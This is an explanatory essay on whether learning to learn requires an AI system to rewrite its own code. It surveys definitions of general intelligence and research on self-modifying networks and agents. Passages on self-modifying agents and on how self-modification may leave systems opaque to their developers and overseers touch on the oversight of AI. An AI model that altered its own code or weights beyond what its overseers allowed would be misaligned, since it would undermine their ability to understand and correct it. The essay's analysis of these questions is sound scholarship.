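# Whether learning to learn requires a system to modify its own code

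## The question, and the background it needs

Machine learning is the branch of computing that deals with programs whose behaviour changes with experience. For example, a program may sort mail better after a month of use than on its first day, without anyone having told it what to do differently. A program that learns to learn, which is also called meta-learning, gets better at learning, so that a new task takes less time or fewer examples than earlier tasks did. A common argument is that a general artificial intelligence (AI), one competent across a very wide range of tasks, would have to learn to learn, and could do so only by rewriting its own program. On this view, its designers would then no longer know what the program is.

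The difficulty goes back to the beginnings of the field. In 1950, in a section of *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* headed "Learning Machines", the British mathematician Alan Turing raised the paradox of how the rules of a learning machine can change. A machine's rules ought to describe completely how it will react, whatever its history and whatever changes it undergoes, so they should hold for all time.

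Turing accepted that the complete rules cannot change, but he argued that the rules which change in learning are of a "less pretentious kind, claiming only an ephemeral validity". A page earlier, he had given examples from an imagined machine with a built-in system of logic and a store full of propositions. Some of the propositions are orders about how to reason, such as an order to stop using a method once another has proved quicker. A teacher may supply such an order, or the machine may arrive at it by induction from its own results. Either way, the machine reasons differently afterwards, but the part of its construction that makes it carry out well-established orders does not change.

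Turing then invited the reader to draw a parallel with the Constitution of the United States, but he did not explain it, and it can be read in two ways. Congress passes and repeals statutes under a procedure that the Constitution lays down, which fits a machine in which only the minor rules change. But the Constitution can also be amended, under a procedure set out in one of its own articles, and most lawyers would probably say that this article is itself open to amendment. That fits a machine in which the highest written rules change under their own authority. The first reading is more natural, since Turing had just granted that the complete rules are fixed.

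### A filter that learns

The spam filter in programmer Paul Graham's *A Plan for Spam* (2002) helps pin down the vocabulary. Graham first spent about six months writing rules by hand. Simple rules did surprisingly well (looking for the word "click" caught 79.7% of his spam), but the last few per cent were very hard to catch, and stricter rules threw away more legitimate mail. So he had the program derive its rules from the mail instead. The user gets two delete buttons, one for ordinary mail and one for spam, and the program counts how often each word appears in each pile.

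From these counts the program works out a score for every word, which estimates the probability that a message containing the word is spam. In the simplest version, which Graham set out in another essay, the score is the word's rate in spam divided by the sum of its rates in spam and in legitimate mail. If "cash" occurs in 200 of 1,000 spam messages and in 3 of 500 legitimate ones, the rates are 0.2 and 0.006, and the score is 0.2 / 0.206, or about 0.971. When a new message arrives, the program picks the fifteen words whose scores lie furthest from 0.5 and combines them:

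p₁p₂…p₁₅ / (p₁p₂…p₁₅ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₁₅))

If the result is above 0.9, the message goes to the spam folder.

Now suppose the user takes a job at a bank, and the next hundred legitimate messages all contain "cash". The word has then occurred in 103 of 600 legitimate messages, and its score drops from 0.971 to about 0.54, which makes it nearly useless as evidence. The filter now treats the user's mail differently, but only a table of numbers has changed, not the program's code. In Turing's terms, the program is the fixed rule, and "cash suggests spam" was an ephemeral one.

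The table can also hold things that the programmer did not know. In Graham's mail, the string "ff0000", which tells a mail program to display bright red, turned out to be as good a sign of spam as any pornographic term. Graham had not thought of it, but the program found it from the counts.

### Code, data and interpreters

A program is a list of instructions for a computer, also called code, and data are what the code acts on. In the filter, the procedure for counting words and combining scores is code, while the messages, the counts and the scores are data.

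Turing explained the distinction through the human computer, a clerk who did calculations by hand. The clerk has a book of rules, which he must follow exactly, and paper for his sums. In a digital computer, one store serves as both the book and the paper. Turing's example of an instruction was to add the number in position 6809 to the number in position 4302 and put the result back in 4302. The machine might hold this as 6809430217, where the last two digits name the operation. Nothing in those ten digits marks them as an instruction rather than a number to be used in a calculation. They become an instruction when the control, the part of the machine that fetches and carries out instructions, reads them as one.

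A stored-program computer keeps its instructions in the same memory as its data, and nearly all computers since about 1950 have been of this type. In *'Stored Program Concept' Considered Harmful*, the historian Thomas Haigh (2013) traced the term to an IBM team in 1949 and argued that it has since gathered too many meanings to be useful to historians. In the sense relevant here, instructions sit in memory as numbers, so a running program can overwrite them like any other number. Historians usually date the idea of the stored program to a 1945 report, circulated under John von Neumann's name, on a planned American machine called the EDVAC. Programs for the EDVAC were to alter themselves routinely, for example to end a loop or to step through a list. However, one bit in each word of memory marked it as instruction or data, and a program could change only the address in an instruction, not the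 operation.

It is somewhat unclear how much early computer builders valued programs' ability to change their own instructions. *Stored-program Computers* (University of Manchester, 1997) describes this as the benefit people saw immediately in the machine that ran at Manchester in 1948. Haigh found that many builders in the 1940s cared more about getting a powerful machine out of few vacuum tubes. The technique was necessary on such primitive hardware, but programmers today seldom use it.

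Most programmers write in a language that the hardware cannot carry out directly. *Interpreting Computer Programs*, from the online textbook Composing Programs, describes a Python program as "just a collection of text" until another program, the interpreter, carries it out. In a programming textbook that Source Academy publishes in a JavaScript edition, Harold Abelson and Gerald Jay Sussman write that what gives a program its meaning "is just another program", and they regard this as the most fundamental idea in programming.

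Whether something counts as code or data depends on the level at which someone describes the system. Graham gave the core of his filter as a few lines of Lisp, a programming language. At his level, those lines are code and the word scores are data. At the level of the Lisp interpreter, which runs the lines, the code is the interpreter's own and Graham's lines are input read from memory. At the level of the processor, the interpreter is another pattern in memory. Anyone who says that a system does or does not change its code therefore has to specify the level.

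### Weights, training and working state

Modern AI systems are mostly neural networks, which are large arrangements of simple arithmetical units, loosely modelled on nerve cells, that pass numbers to one another. Turing sketched a similar idea in a 1948 report, reprinted in *The Essential Turing* (2004). He described neuron-like elements with largely random connections, which training organises by making some pathways effective and others not. In today's networks each connection has a number, its weight, which sets how strongly one unit affects the next. The weights determine how the network turns an input into an output, much as the word scores determine which messages Graham's filter discards. A large network has billions of weights, but the code that runs it can be quite short.

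Training sets a network's weights. A training program shows the network examples or has it attempt tasks, measures how far the results are from what the developers want, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this many times. After training, people use the network by giving it their own inputs. The filter mixes training and use, since each click on a delete button trains it a little. But developers of large language models, the networks behind chatbots, usually train the model first and then offer it to the public with its weights fixed, which makes it a frozen model.

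A system's working state is everything that changes while it runs with its code and weights fixed. In a frozen model, this includes the numbers passing between the units and the context, which is the text of the conversation so far. Both change with every word. In some systems, the working state also includes notes kept in a separate memory. The filter's working state is only the words of the message it is examining and a partly computed product, and the program discards both once it has filed the message.

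### Who sets the rules of learning

Graham's filter learns, but Graham designed how it learns. He was more afraid of losing real mail than of reading spam, so in the full version he doubled all the counts from legitimate mail. With that change, the score of "cash" in the example above drops from 0.971 to 0.943 on the same messages. He gave unfamiliar words a score of 0.4 and kept every score between 0.01 and 0.99. By his own account, he found these figures by trial and error. *Better Bayesian Filtering* describes a later change he made to what counts as a word. Every form of "free" had previously scored 0.7602, but under the new rule "FREE" in a subject line scored 0.9999 and "free" in the body of a message scored 0.6546.

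There are two processes here. In the fast one, which researchers call the inner loop, the filter adjusts its scores to one person's mail. In the slow one, the outer loop, somebody or something tries out ways of learning and keeps those that work. For the filter, a man at a keyboard ran the outer loop. Turing proposed the same division for his learning machine. He suggested programming something like a child's mind instead of an adult's, educating it, seeing how well it learns, and then trying another. He compared the structure of the child machine to hereditary material, changes between machines to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection. Educating a child machine is the inner loop, and trying one machine after another is the outer loop. A computer can also run the outer loop, and the definition doesn't require the outer loop to be part of the system that learns.

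Learning to learn has a wide and a strict sense, which people often confuse. In the wide sense, a system learns to learn if it gets better at learning new tasks as it meets more of them, by whatever mechanism. In the strict sense, it must change its own learning algorithm and also be able to change the rules for making such changes. A filter that learned to learn in the strict sense would choose its own factor in place of Graham's 2, and could also revise its method of choosing.

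### The argument in four premises

People seldom write the argument from generality to ignorance out in full. It tends to appear in a sentence or two, with the steps folded together. The following is a reconstruction, not a quotation from any one author:

1. A general system must be able to learn to learn.
2. Learning to learn means changing one's own rules of learning.
3. Those rules are the system's code, so a general system modifies its own code.
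4. Designers cannot know a program that rewrites itself, so a general system is opaque to them.

Here, a program is opaque to a person who cannot follow its workings well enough to explain or predict what it does, so a program may be opaque to its users but clear to its author. Self-modification, which premise 3 attributes to the system, is a change to the system's code or weights caused by the system's own operation. Graham's change to what the filter counts as a word was not self-modification, because he made it by hand.

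All four ideas have respectable precedents. In a 1952 radio discussion, Turing hoped for a "snowball effect" in which a machine, while learning one thing, would also be "learning to learn more efficiently". If that did not happen, he thought, the machine lacked something that an intelligent human mind has. This is close to premise 1. In the same discussion, his Manchester colleague Max Newman described a program that changes an instruction as it learns. Given a chess problem, the program tries random first moves and works out their consequences. When it finds the right move, it replaces the instruction to choose at random with an instruction to play that move. From then on it prints the solution at once, even if the programmer never knew the solution beforehand. Newman added that usually the data change and the instructions stay fixed, but that it is just as simple to have the instructions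 change now and then.

The closest precedent for the whole argument is older still. In *Lecture to L.M.S. Feb. 20 1947*, given to the London Mathematical Society, Turing (1947) described a machine whose initial instructions could modify those same instructions if good reason arose. After a while the instructions might have changed "out of all recognition" with the machine still doing worthwhile calculations, perhaps the ones its makers wanted and by a more efficient method. Nobody would have foreseen its progress when the first instructions went in. Turing said he wanted a machine that can learn from experience, and that letting it alter its own instructions "provides the mechanism for this". His claim is weaker than premise 3 because he did not say that this was the only mechanism for learning. He also added straight away that the mechanism alone does not get us very far. In 1950 he remarked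 that the teacher of a learning machine will often not know quite what is going on inside it, but he did not connect this with the machine altering its own instructions.

The conclusion about designers depends on every premise. If one fails, general systems might still be opaque, but for some other reason. The International AI Safety Report, as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*, warns that the way models acquire new capabilities is often difficult to foresee "even for developers". If self-modification makes systems opaque, the people who build or oversee them could keep them intelligible by forbidding them to alter their own code, though the systems would lose generality, but if the cause lies elsewhere, developers and overseers would still not understand their systems after such a ban.

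## Narrow and general AI: what the definitions require

According to Premise 1, a general system must be able to learn to learn. Whether this is true depends on what makes a system general, and researchers disagree about that. Some define generality by what a system can do, others by what it can learn to do.

Narrow AI is easier to define than general AI. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) traces the usual meaning through the writings of the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A narrow system performs a fixed set of tasks in one domain, perhaps better than any person. The usual example is Deep Blue, an IBM machine that could only play chess but beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

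A narrow system can learn. Graham's spam filter learns from every click, but only about spam, while Deep Blue's skill came from its engineers. Both are narrow because they handle a small range of tasks. So if learning to learn is part of generality, that must follow from the definitions of general AI.

### Doing well in many environments

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected definitions from psychologists and distilled them into one: intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned this into a formula. An agent is anything that receives observations and rewards and sends back actions. An environment is whatever sits at the other end, such as a maze, a coin-tossing game or an opponent at chess. Nobody tells the agent which environment it is in. It has only the history of what it has seen, done and earned,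 and formally it is just a rule that turns any such history into a next action. The agent's score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, and the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate and whose total reward is at most 1. V is the total reward the agent can expect in μ. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most.

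Suppose there are only three environments, with K equal to 2, 3 and 4. Their weights are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16. A specialist that scores 1 in the first and 0 in the others has a total of 0.25. A generalist that scores 0.6 in all three has a slightly higher total of 0.6 × 0.4375, or 0.2625.

The margin is small, and the generalist would lose if it scored 0.57 in each environment. The result also depends on the language of the programs, because K depends on it. If another language shortened the first environment's program to 1 bit without changing the other two, the specialist would score 0.5 and the generalist about 0.41. Legg and Hutter accept that a change of language can reorder agents, though they expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent ones. Real specialists usually do worse than this toy one because their tasks are complicated. Chess requires a long program, so its weight is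 tiny. On this measure, Deep Blue scores below a crude learner that keeps a table of which action has earned the most reward after each observation and acts at random one time in ten.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging decisions across a wide range of environments, but rejects the weights' basis in Occam's razor, the preference for simple hypotheses. No program can compute K in general, so nobody can calculate an agent's exact score. Legg and Veness (2011) estimated it instead in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

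The formula has no term for learning, but an agent needs something like learning to score highly. If two environments differ only in which of two buttons gives a reward, an agent that always presses the left button does perfectly in one and gets nothing in the other. An agent that tries the left button and switches if it gets no reward does well in both, because its behaviour depends on its experience. Some environments are long series of related puzzles, in which an agent that becomes quicker from one puzzle to the next gets more reward. Learning to learn, in the wide sense, therefore raises an agent's score.

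Legg and Hutter write that their definition "places no limits on the internal workings of the agent". An agent whose rule for switching buttons never changes would get the same score as a program that constantly rewrote itself but pressed the same buttons.

### Acquiring skills efficiently

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that performance is the wrong measure of intelligence. Developers can produce skill without intelligence, either by writing the solution into the program or by supplying unlimited training data. One of his examples is a program that handles each new situation by finding the most similar past one in a table and using the correct response stored with it. With enough data it could master any video game, but it would never get better at handling situations unlike those in its data.

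Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns prior knowledge and experience into new skills. The measure applies to a chosen scope of tasks and accounts for how much those tasks differ from what the system has already encountered. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same amount of practice on tasks they did not know in advance, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent.

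The ability to generalize comes in degrees. At the lowest, a system handles new examples of a known task, such as unfamiliar photographs of cats. At a higher degree, it handles unforeseen situations across a broad field of activity, like a robot that can walk into a random kitchen and make coffee. At the highest, it handles entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. Chollet reserves "generality" for this last ability when it covers the range of tasks that people face. He also asks whether a task was new to the system's developers, because otherwise a test may only measure what they foresaw.

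Chollet's definition of intelligence includes learning, but not quite learning to learn. He holds that people are born with assumptions about how to learn, which he calls meta-learning priors, and he counts these as part of intelligence. A system that started with excellent learning methods and never improved them could score very highly.

His formal model of an intelligent system is similar. It has a state, which is a string of bits, and two functions. One produces a program for the current task from the state, and the other updates the state after feedback. The functions stay fixed while the system produces new programs. However, the bits can encode instructions that the functions carry out, so the model does not exclude self-modification either.

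*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficiency in acquiring skills, but accepts that this efficiency is one manifestation of it. That seems right about the everyday word, but Chollet claimed only that his definition was useful, not that it was the one true definition.

### Learning anything

An older definition, from Voss's *Essentials of general intelligence* (2002), is the closest to premise 1. Voss describes general intelligence as "the ability to learn anything", at least in principle, and adds that a general system can improve its own cognitive ability through self-directed learning. He thinks such a system needs, among other abilities, control over its own internal settings, such as its learning rate. If this is what "general" means, premise 1 is true by definition.

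The same text also counts against premise 3. Voss lists adapting "without program changes" as an advantage of general systems, because they learn their capabilities instead of having a programmer code them. In his design, what the system learns goes into a network that reorganises itself. This is self-modification of a sort, since the network's connections serve the same function as weights, but the program stays the same. Voss expects the system eventually to understand its own design and improve it deliberately, but only in a second phase that begins once the system is intelligent enough, so redesigning itself is a result of intelligence rather than a condition for it.

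The definition in Wang's *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* sounds more demanding. Wang defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt to one's environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. The system has limited processing power, and new tasks on any subject may arrive at any moment. The opposite of intelligence, on this definition, is "having a constant and invariant ability".

An intelligent system can still have fixed parts under this definition. Wang designed the reasoning system NARS around it, yet the system's grammar, inference rules and control routines are mostly built in, and experience hardly affects them. Its beliefs, goals and skills remain open to revision throughout. This is similar to Turing's learning machine, whose construction stays the same while the rules it has learned change.

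Learners can also be ranked by how much of their situation is new to them. At the lowest level, a system chooses among outputs its designer listed, using inputs its designer picked. At the next level, it can do one substantial task, such as assembling furniture, in a setting with features nobody knew about beforehand. Higher levels add more tasks, then more kinds of situation, then more kinds of environment. A general system would learn many unfamiliar tasks in many unfamiliar places on its own.

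This ladder does not specify how a system learns, but some researchers who use such rankings also require a general system to direct its own mental growth, which for them includes reprogramming parts of itself. A general system therefore modifies its own code by their definition. They allow that a mostly fixed learning mechanism may be enough for some range of environments, but argue that a system able to invent new mechanisms could cover a wider range. This claim about what works may be true, but it needs evidence that a definition cannot supply.

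### Matching people

Many recent definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) measure systems against people. The 2023 "Levels of AGI" framework of Morris and colleagues was an early attempt to make this comparison precise. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises the framework as separating depth (how well a system performs) from breadth (how many kinds of task it covers). Neither describes how the system works internally.

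*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as a system whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its test covers ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of the total, derived from a theory that psychologists built from more than a century of ability testing. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but like GPT-4 it got zero for long-term memory storage. Developers have since released stronger models, so these scores are historical.

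Two of the ten abilities involve learning. Long-term memory storage is the ability to keep taking in new information, so a system that could store nothing new would score at most 90%. On-the-spot reasoning includes working out an unstated rule from feedback. None of the ten is the ability to get better at learning or to change oneself. One could argue that a well-educated adult has learned how to learn, and that a machine could match one only by doing the same, but the tests do not measure this.

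*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits this approach with a precise standard of comparison but faults the definition for not stating whether it is enough for a system to perform well when prompted. A system could arguably qualify without ever undertaking anything on its own, whereas Voss had in mind a self-directed learner.

### A table, a newborn and a language model

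Three test cases show how much these definitions differ. The first is a huge fixed lookup table, an example that goes back to the philosopher Ned Block. The table has an entry for every possible history of inputs up to some length, and each entry holds a good next response. With 1,000 possible inputs and histories of 20 inputs, it would need about 10^60 entries, far more than the number of atoms in the Earth, so it is only a thought experiment.

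The table's responses vary with experience because each entry depends on the whole history. If someone types in a name and asks for it ten inputs later, the right entry already contains the name. The table could seem to learn faster as a session went on. But only the record of the history so far changes while the table runs, and that record is working state.

Legg and Hutter accept the table as intelligent, saying they do not care whether an agent succeeds through a clever algorithm or an absurdly large store of answers. A finite table can come as close as one likes to any agent's score, because very complex environments and very distant rewards add almost nothing to that score. The table would also pass the tests of Hendrycks and colleagues if it covered the test sessions, since the tests measure behaviour.

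The definitions based on learning exclude a lookup table that holds every answer in advance. Chollet would credit the intelligence to whoever compiled the table. Voss would reject the table because it learns nothing, and Wang would reject it because it never has to work with insufficient knowledge.

The verdicts are almost reversed for a newborn child. The child cannot read, count or answer a question, and would score close to zero against a well-educated adult. But it can learn a wide range of things very efficiently, which is what Chollet and Voss look for, and it also fits Wang's definition.

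Legg and Hutter discuss whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult, and treat it as a question of time scale. Their formula adds up reward over the whole interaction. A newborn would do badly in environments that give rewards only at the start and much better in those that leave it time to learn.

The third case is a large language model of late 2026 with frozen weights. It can do a very wide range of tasks in text and pick up new ones from examples or feedback in its input. The Legg-Hutter measure counts this as fully as any other kind of learning. Nobody can compute the score, but the model's would presumably be far higher than Deep Blue's. Compared with the educated adult, it would be weakest in lasting memory. Voss and Wang both want learning to continue throughout a system's life. A frozen model meets that condition within a conversation but not across conversations, unless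 it can carry information over in notes or some other store.

Whether a language model counts as intelligent under Chollet's definition depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. He treats a procedure that trains networks to play games as an intelligent system, and each finished network as only a "skill program", the procedure's fixed output. On that reading, the language model is a product of intelligence. But a model that acquires a new skill from a few examples is also doing what Chollet's intelligent systems do, with its context as the state that changes. In 2019 he placed the neural networks of the time on the lowest level of generalisation, close in kind to the nearest-match table, but left open that later ones might do better. How well a current model does on his measure depends on how new the task is, which is hard to establish when the training data is so large.

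### Objections to the contrast itself

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) argues that human intelligence is not general. On this view, evolution equipped people for a limited set of tasks, and they seem general to themselves because they cannot see the tasks outside that set. Magnus Carlsen, for example, may be the best human chess player ever, but programs that are not especially hard to write play far better. Chollet similarly notes that people are good at finding the shortest route through a few points on a map, but do worse than one of the simplest rules of thumb when asked for the longest.

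Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have replied that a brain is general in the sense that it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that because people have limited time and memory, they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

They conclude that definitions based on human abilities are not really about generality, while definitions that cover every computable task set an impossible goal. For the second point they cite the No Free Lunch theorem, which implies that all methods do equally well on average over every possible problem. This is a weak objection to Legg and Hutter, who had already replied that the theorem gives all problems equal weight and their measure does not. The complaint that Legg and Hutter value ability over adaptability also seems mistaken, since an agent that does not know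 which environment it is in has to adapt to do well. The objection about limited resources is stronger because no real system could do well in every environment, though the measure can still rank systems that fall short.

Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence has been proposed as a replacement for AGI. It describes a system that can learn to exceed people at anything important that people do, and can also learn to do tasks that people cannot. It is measured by how quickly the system learns new tasks and how many kinds it can learn. A system with a fast learning method that never changes would therefore qualify.

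Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue against the idea of a single scale that runs from narrow AI through human level to superintelligence. They expect AI to be "strange intelligence", combining superhuman and subhuman abilities and making errors that few people would make. They are willing to define general intelligence as the ability to achieve many goals in many environments, but they see no way to combine these goals and environments into one number that is not arbitrary.

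GPT-5's overall score depends on how the ten abilities are weighted. It scored 57% with equal weights, which are a reasonable choice but not the only one. If knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted for 20% each and the other seven abilities shared the rest equally, the same results would give 74%. If memory storage counted for half, they would give 32%.

If they are right, no threshold separates general systems from narrow ones, so there is no point at which learning to learn becomes necessary. Premise 1 would have to become a statement of degree: the wider the range of tasks a system has to master, the more it gains from learning to learn.

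*Narrow and general intelligence* (Markose, Prescott and colleagues, 2026), an editorial for a collection of papers, comes closest to making self-reference part of general intelligence. It traces the broad scope of human intelligence to the need to stay alive in changing and often hostile conditions, and links complex life to "self-referential" processing of information. This means that an organism represents itself, not that it rewrites itself. Sheri Markose's main example is the immune system, which keeps a map of the body's own products and uses it to recognise intruders. Immune cells do rearrange some of their own DNA for this work, but its purpose is to protect the body's code from interference. Markose also objects to calling self-improving programs "Gödel machines", because she thinks the name misses the point of Gödel's logic. Applied to general AI, this view would favour a system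 that can recognise and guard its own code. However, the editorial offers a bold hypothesis about biology rather than a worked-out definition.

### Whether generality brings learning to learn

Most of the definitions do not contain premise 1, so it needs an argument. One argument starts from the No Free Lunch theorem, which Chollet takes to mean that learning from data requires assumptions about the data. Assumptions that suit one kind of task often suit another badly, so a system with limited time and very varied tasks would benefit from adapting its way of learning to the tasks it meets. Capable general systems are therefore likely to learn to learn in the wide sense.

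The argument from the theorem does not show that a system must learn to learn in the strict sense, in which the rules for changing the learning algorithm must also be open to change. A method for adjusting how a system learns rests on assumptions, and so would a method for adjusting that method. The system therefore has to start with some assumptions that came from its makers or from evolution, and the theorem does not imply that it must later revise them.

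The table shows what each definition requires, with learning to learn taken in the wide sense.

| What makes a system general or intelligent | Learning | Learning to learn | Changing its own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success in many environments (Legg and Hutter) | Not named, but behaviour must depend on experience | Rewarded, not required | Not required |
| Efficiency in acquiring skills (Chollet) | Required | Not required | Not required |
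| Ability to learn anything (Voss) | Required | Required | Not required, expected later |
| Adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources (Wang) | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Learning unfamiliar tasks in unfamiliar settings | Required | Required in some versions | Required in some versions |
| Matching a well-educated adult (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Required | Not tested | Not required |
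| Superhuman adaptability (Goldfeder and colleagues) | Required | Not required | Not required |

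## What counts as a system modifying its own code

According to premise 3, the rules by which a system learns are its code, so a system that changes those rules modifies its code. Turing's learning machine casts some doubt on this, because it can adopt a stored order about how to reason while the part that carries out orders stays the same. Whether adopting such an order counts as self-modification depends on what changes, what makes the change, and whether the running system changes or only a later one.

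### What changes

A system built around a neural network can change at any of the levels below. The scaffold is the ordinary software that gives a language model tools, memory and instructions.

| Level | Example of a change |
|---|---|
| Working state | The model reads a user's correction and follows it for the rest of the conversation |
| Weights | Further training shifts the numbers that turn inputs into outputs |
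| Update rule | The formula that adjusts the weights after an error gets a new term |
| Scaffold | A new routine runs some tests before the model hands in its work |
| Training code | A program starts to pick harder examples for the next round of training |
| Hardware | A chip with different circuits does the arithmetic |

A programmer would call the scaffold and the training code "code", and usually the update rule too, since it is a formula in the training program. Neural network researchers often use the word more broadly. *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself* (Irie, Schlag and colleagues, 2022) starts from the claim that a network's weight matrix "is its program". The software that runs a network resembles an interpreter, because it does much the same multiplications and additions whatever the task, and the weights determine what the network does. In this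 broader sense, training a network counts as writing a program.

Whether a change is to code does not determine how deep it goes. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of AI programs that write software, ranks changes by how far they reach into the agent. Adding a tool is shallow, even though the tool may be code. Rewriting the scaffold's control flow goes deeper, and changing the weights goes deepest.

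Whether something counts as a weight or as working state can also depend on how one describes the network. Irie and colleagues describe a type of network with a slow part and a fast part. The slow part's weights stay fixed after training, while the fast part's weights usually start at zero for each new sequence of inputs. The slow part changes the fast part's weights with every input, so one can say that the network keeps reprogramming itself. But some networks of this type are mathematically equivalent to a simplified version of the Transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. People normally describe a Transformer in use as having fixed weights and a changing working state, so both descriptions fit the same calculations.

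In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) order the parts of a network by how often they update. In an ordinary Transformer, the parts that relate the words of the context to one another update constantly, while the parts that hold long-term knowledge never update after training. They built a network with parts that update at rates in between. They also argue that a network's architecture and the method that trains it are the same concept at different levels. If they are right, the sharp split between weights and working state comes from current designs and is not essential to learning. The split still matters in practice, because starting a new conversation erases a frozen model's working state but leaves its weights unchanged.

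### What makes the change

Graham changed his filter's definition of a word by hand, while the program changed the word scores. Most neural networks fall between these cases. A program called an optimiser adjusts the weights using a fixed formula, and engineers decide when to run it and on what data.

*A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng et al., 2025) defines self-evolution by what initiates the change, which it calls the "locus of autonomy". A self-evolving agent modifies its weights, context, tools or architecture based on its own experience, to do better later. The effect has to last, so following an instruction once doesn't count. But an agent that explored on its own, saved a note about what worked and used the note in later tasks could qualify without changing any code or weights.

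A system can write code without modifying itself. *SIA* (2026) gives the example of AI Scientist, a 2024 system that produces research while its scaffold stays the same from run to run. Other agents rewrite their scaffold but don't change the underlying model's weights. SIA, the system the paper introduces, changes both its scaffold and the model's weights.

In *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, Perrier (2026) argues that the part of a system that modifies the rest must stay unmodified at least while the change takes place. He calls a system self-modifying if its updates alter features that appear in its description of itself, and strongly self-modifying if they may also alter that description or the tests behind it. Well-known designs for self-modification also hold something fixed. The Gödel machine, a proposed program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is an improvement,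 keeps the background to its proofs fixed. Some agents that edit their own code do not change the benchmark that scores the edits.

Perrier's point rules out a system that changes every part of itself at the same instant, but it allows two parts to take turns rewriting each other until neither has its original form.

Irie and colleagues built a network that comes close to changing all of itself. Its single matrix of weights, W, produces the output and also the changes to W. At each step it applies the rule

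W ← W + σ(β)(v − v̄) ⊗ φ(k)

The key k picks out what to change, v̄ is the value that W currently gives for that key, and v is the value that should replace it. The learning rate σ(β) sets how far the stored value moves from v̄ towards v, and the remaining symbols spread the change over the matrix. In the simplest case, if the current value is 0.2, the new one is 1.0 and the rate is 0.25, the stored value becomes 0.4. The network produces k, v and β from W, so changing W also changes how it makes later changes. However, ordinary training sets the initial weights, and the rule above is a line in a program that the network cannot change.

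In *Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning*, Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2022) point out that learning to learn usually moves the human engineering up a level, because someone has to design the method that searches for learning methods. They replaced that method with networks that modify themselves and a simple policy that gives more computing resources to the networks that perform better. This leaves much less for people to design, but the policy is still a fixed rule that people designed.

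### The same system or a successor

A program can edit itself while it runs, or it can write a new program that runs in its place. The draft paper *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (Yudkowsky, 2013) models self-modification in the second way, as an agent approving the construction of a very similar agent. Many agents that edit their own code also work this way. Those discussed in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) grow a tree of modified versions, in which one version can have several descendants.

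Whether version 2 is the same system as version 1 may depend partly on how people keep records. Perrier notes that ordinary software counts as one continuing thing because of external version records and the institutions that keep them. But if creating any successor counts as self-modification, the term also covers a program that writes a better program and keeps running unchanged beside it. The difference between modifying itself and writing a successor matters in practice for premise 4, because engineers can examine a successor before they switch it on.

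### Infrastructure and content

Thórisson, Nivel and colleagues (2012) try to define self-programming precisely in *Approaches and Assumptions of Self-Programming in Achieving Artificial General Intelligence*. They start from the actions a system can carry out at a given level of description. A system programs itself if it combines these actions into new programs, following principles from its designers but working out the details from experience. At a second level, it also creates new basic actions. At a third, it changes the principles themselves, which is close to learning to learn in the strict sense. They add that the regress stops somewhere, since some program has to control the changes.

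This definition excludes learning that only adjusts parameters, so Graham's filter doesn't program itself. Newman's imagined chess program does, because it replaces its instruction to move at random with a new one. Thórisson and colleagues count reinforcement learning, or learning from rewards, as an approach to self-programming because they consider a policy for choosing actions a program. But in a modern neural network the policy consists of weights, and learning it means adjusting parameters, so the definition seems to both include and exclude these networks.

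Goertzel (2011), in *Self-Programming = Learning about Intelligence-Critical System Features*, doubts that anyone can draw a sharp line between self-programming and learning. He imagines a System A with a very simple base layer in which various thinking processes can run and adapt to one another, and a System B with ten particular processes built into its base. Someone then loads close copies of B's ten processes into A. If both systems improve these processes in the same way, only B counts as programming itself, because the processes are part of its base, while the same change in A counts only as learning.

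Goertzel's other example is OpenCog, his own AI architecture. Its programmers can write an inference process in C++ or store it as a "schema", a small program that the system can change through learning. At the time, OpenCog could not alter its C++ code, but the plan was to let it read that code, reason about it, write a modified version and recompile itself. Goertzel did not think that improving the inference process by editing the C++ would be fundamentally different from making the same improvement to a schema. The schema would run more slowly, but the system would reason in the same new way.

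The problem now arises in practice. In *MemCodex* (2026), a language-model agent rewrites the code of its own memory. Each edit rewrites one method in one layer of the memory or switches a layer on or off, and fixed checks reject versions that break the memory's constraints. A programmer would call this editing code, but the agent could presumably have got some of the same effects by keeping better notes.

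One could let each architecture define its own boundary, but then the same improvement would be self-programming in one system and not in another. Goertzel proposed a matter of degree instead:

self-programming = amount of learning about a feature × how critical the feature is to intelligence

A feature is any reasonably distinct part of the system, such as a stored fact or a C++ function. The amount of learning from a change in a feature is how much more intelligent systems with that change are than similar systems without it. A feature is critical to the extent that changes in it help predict changes in the system's intelligence.

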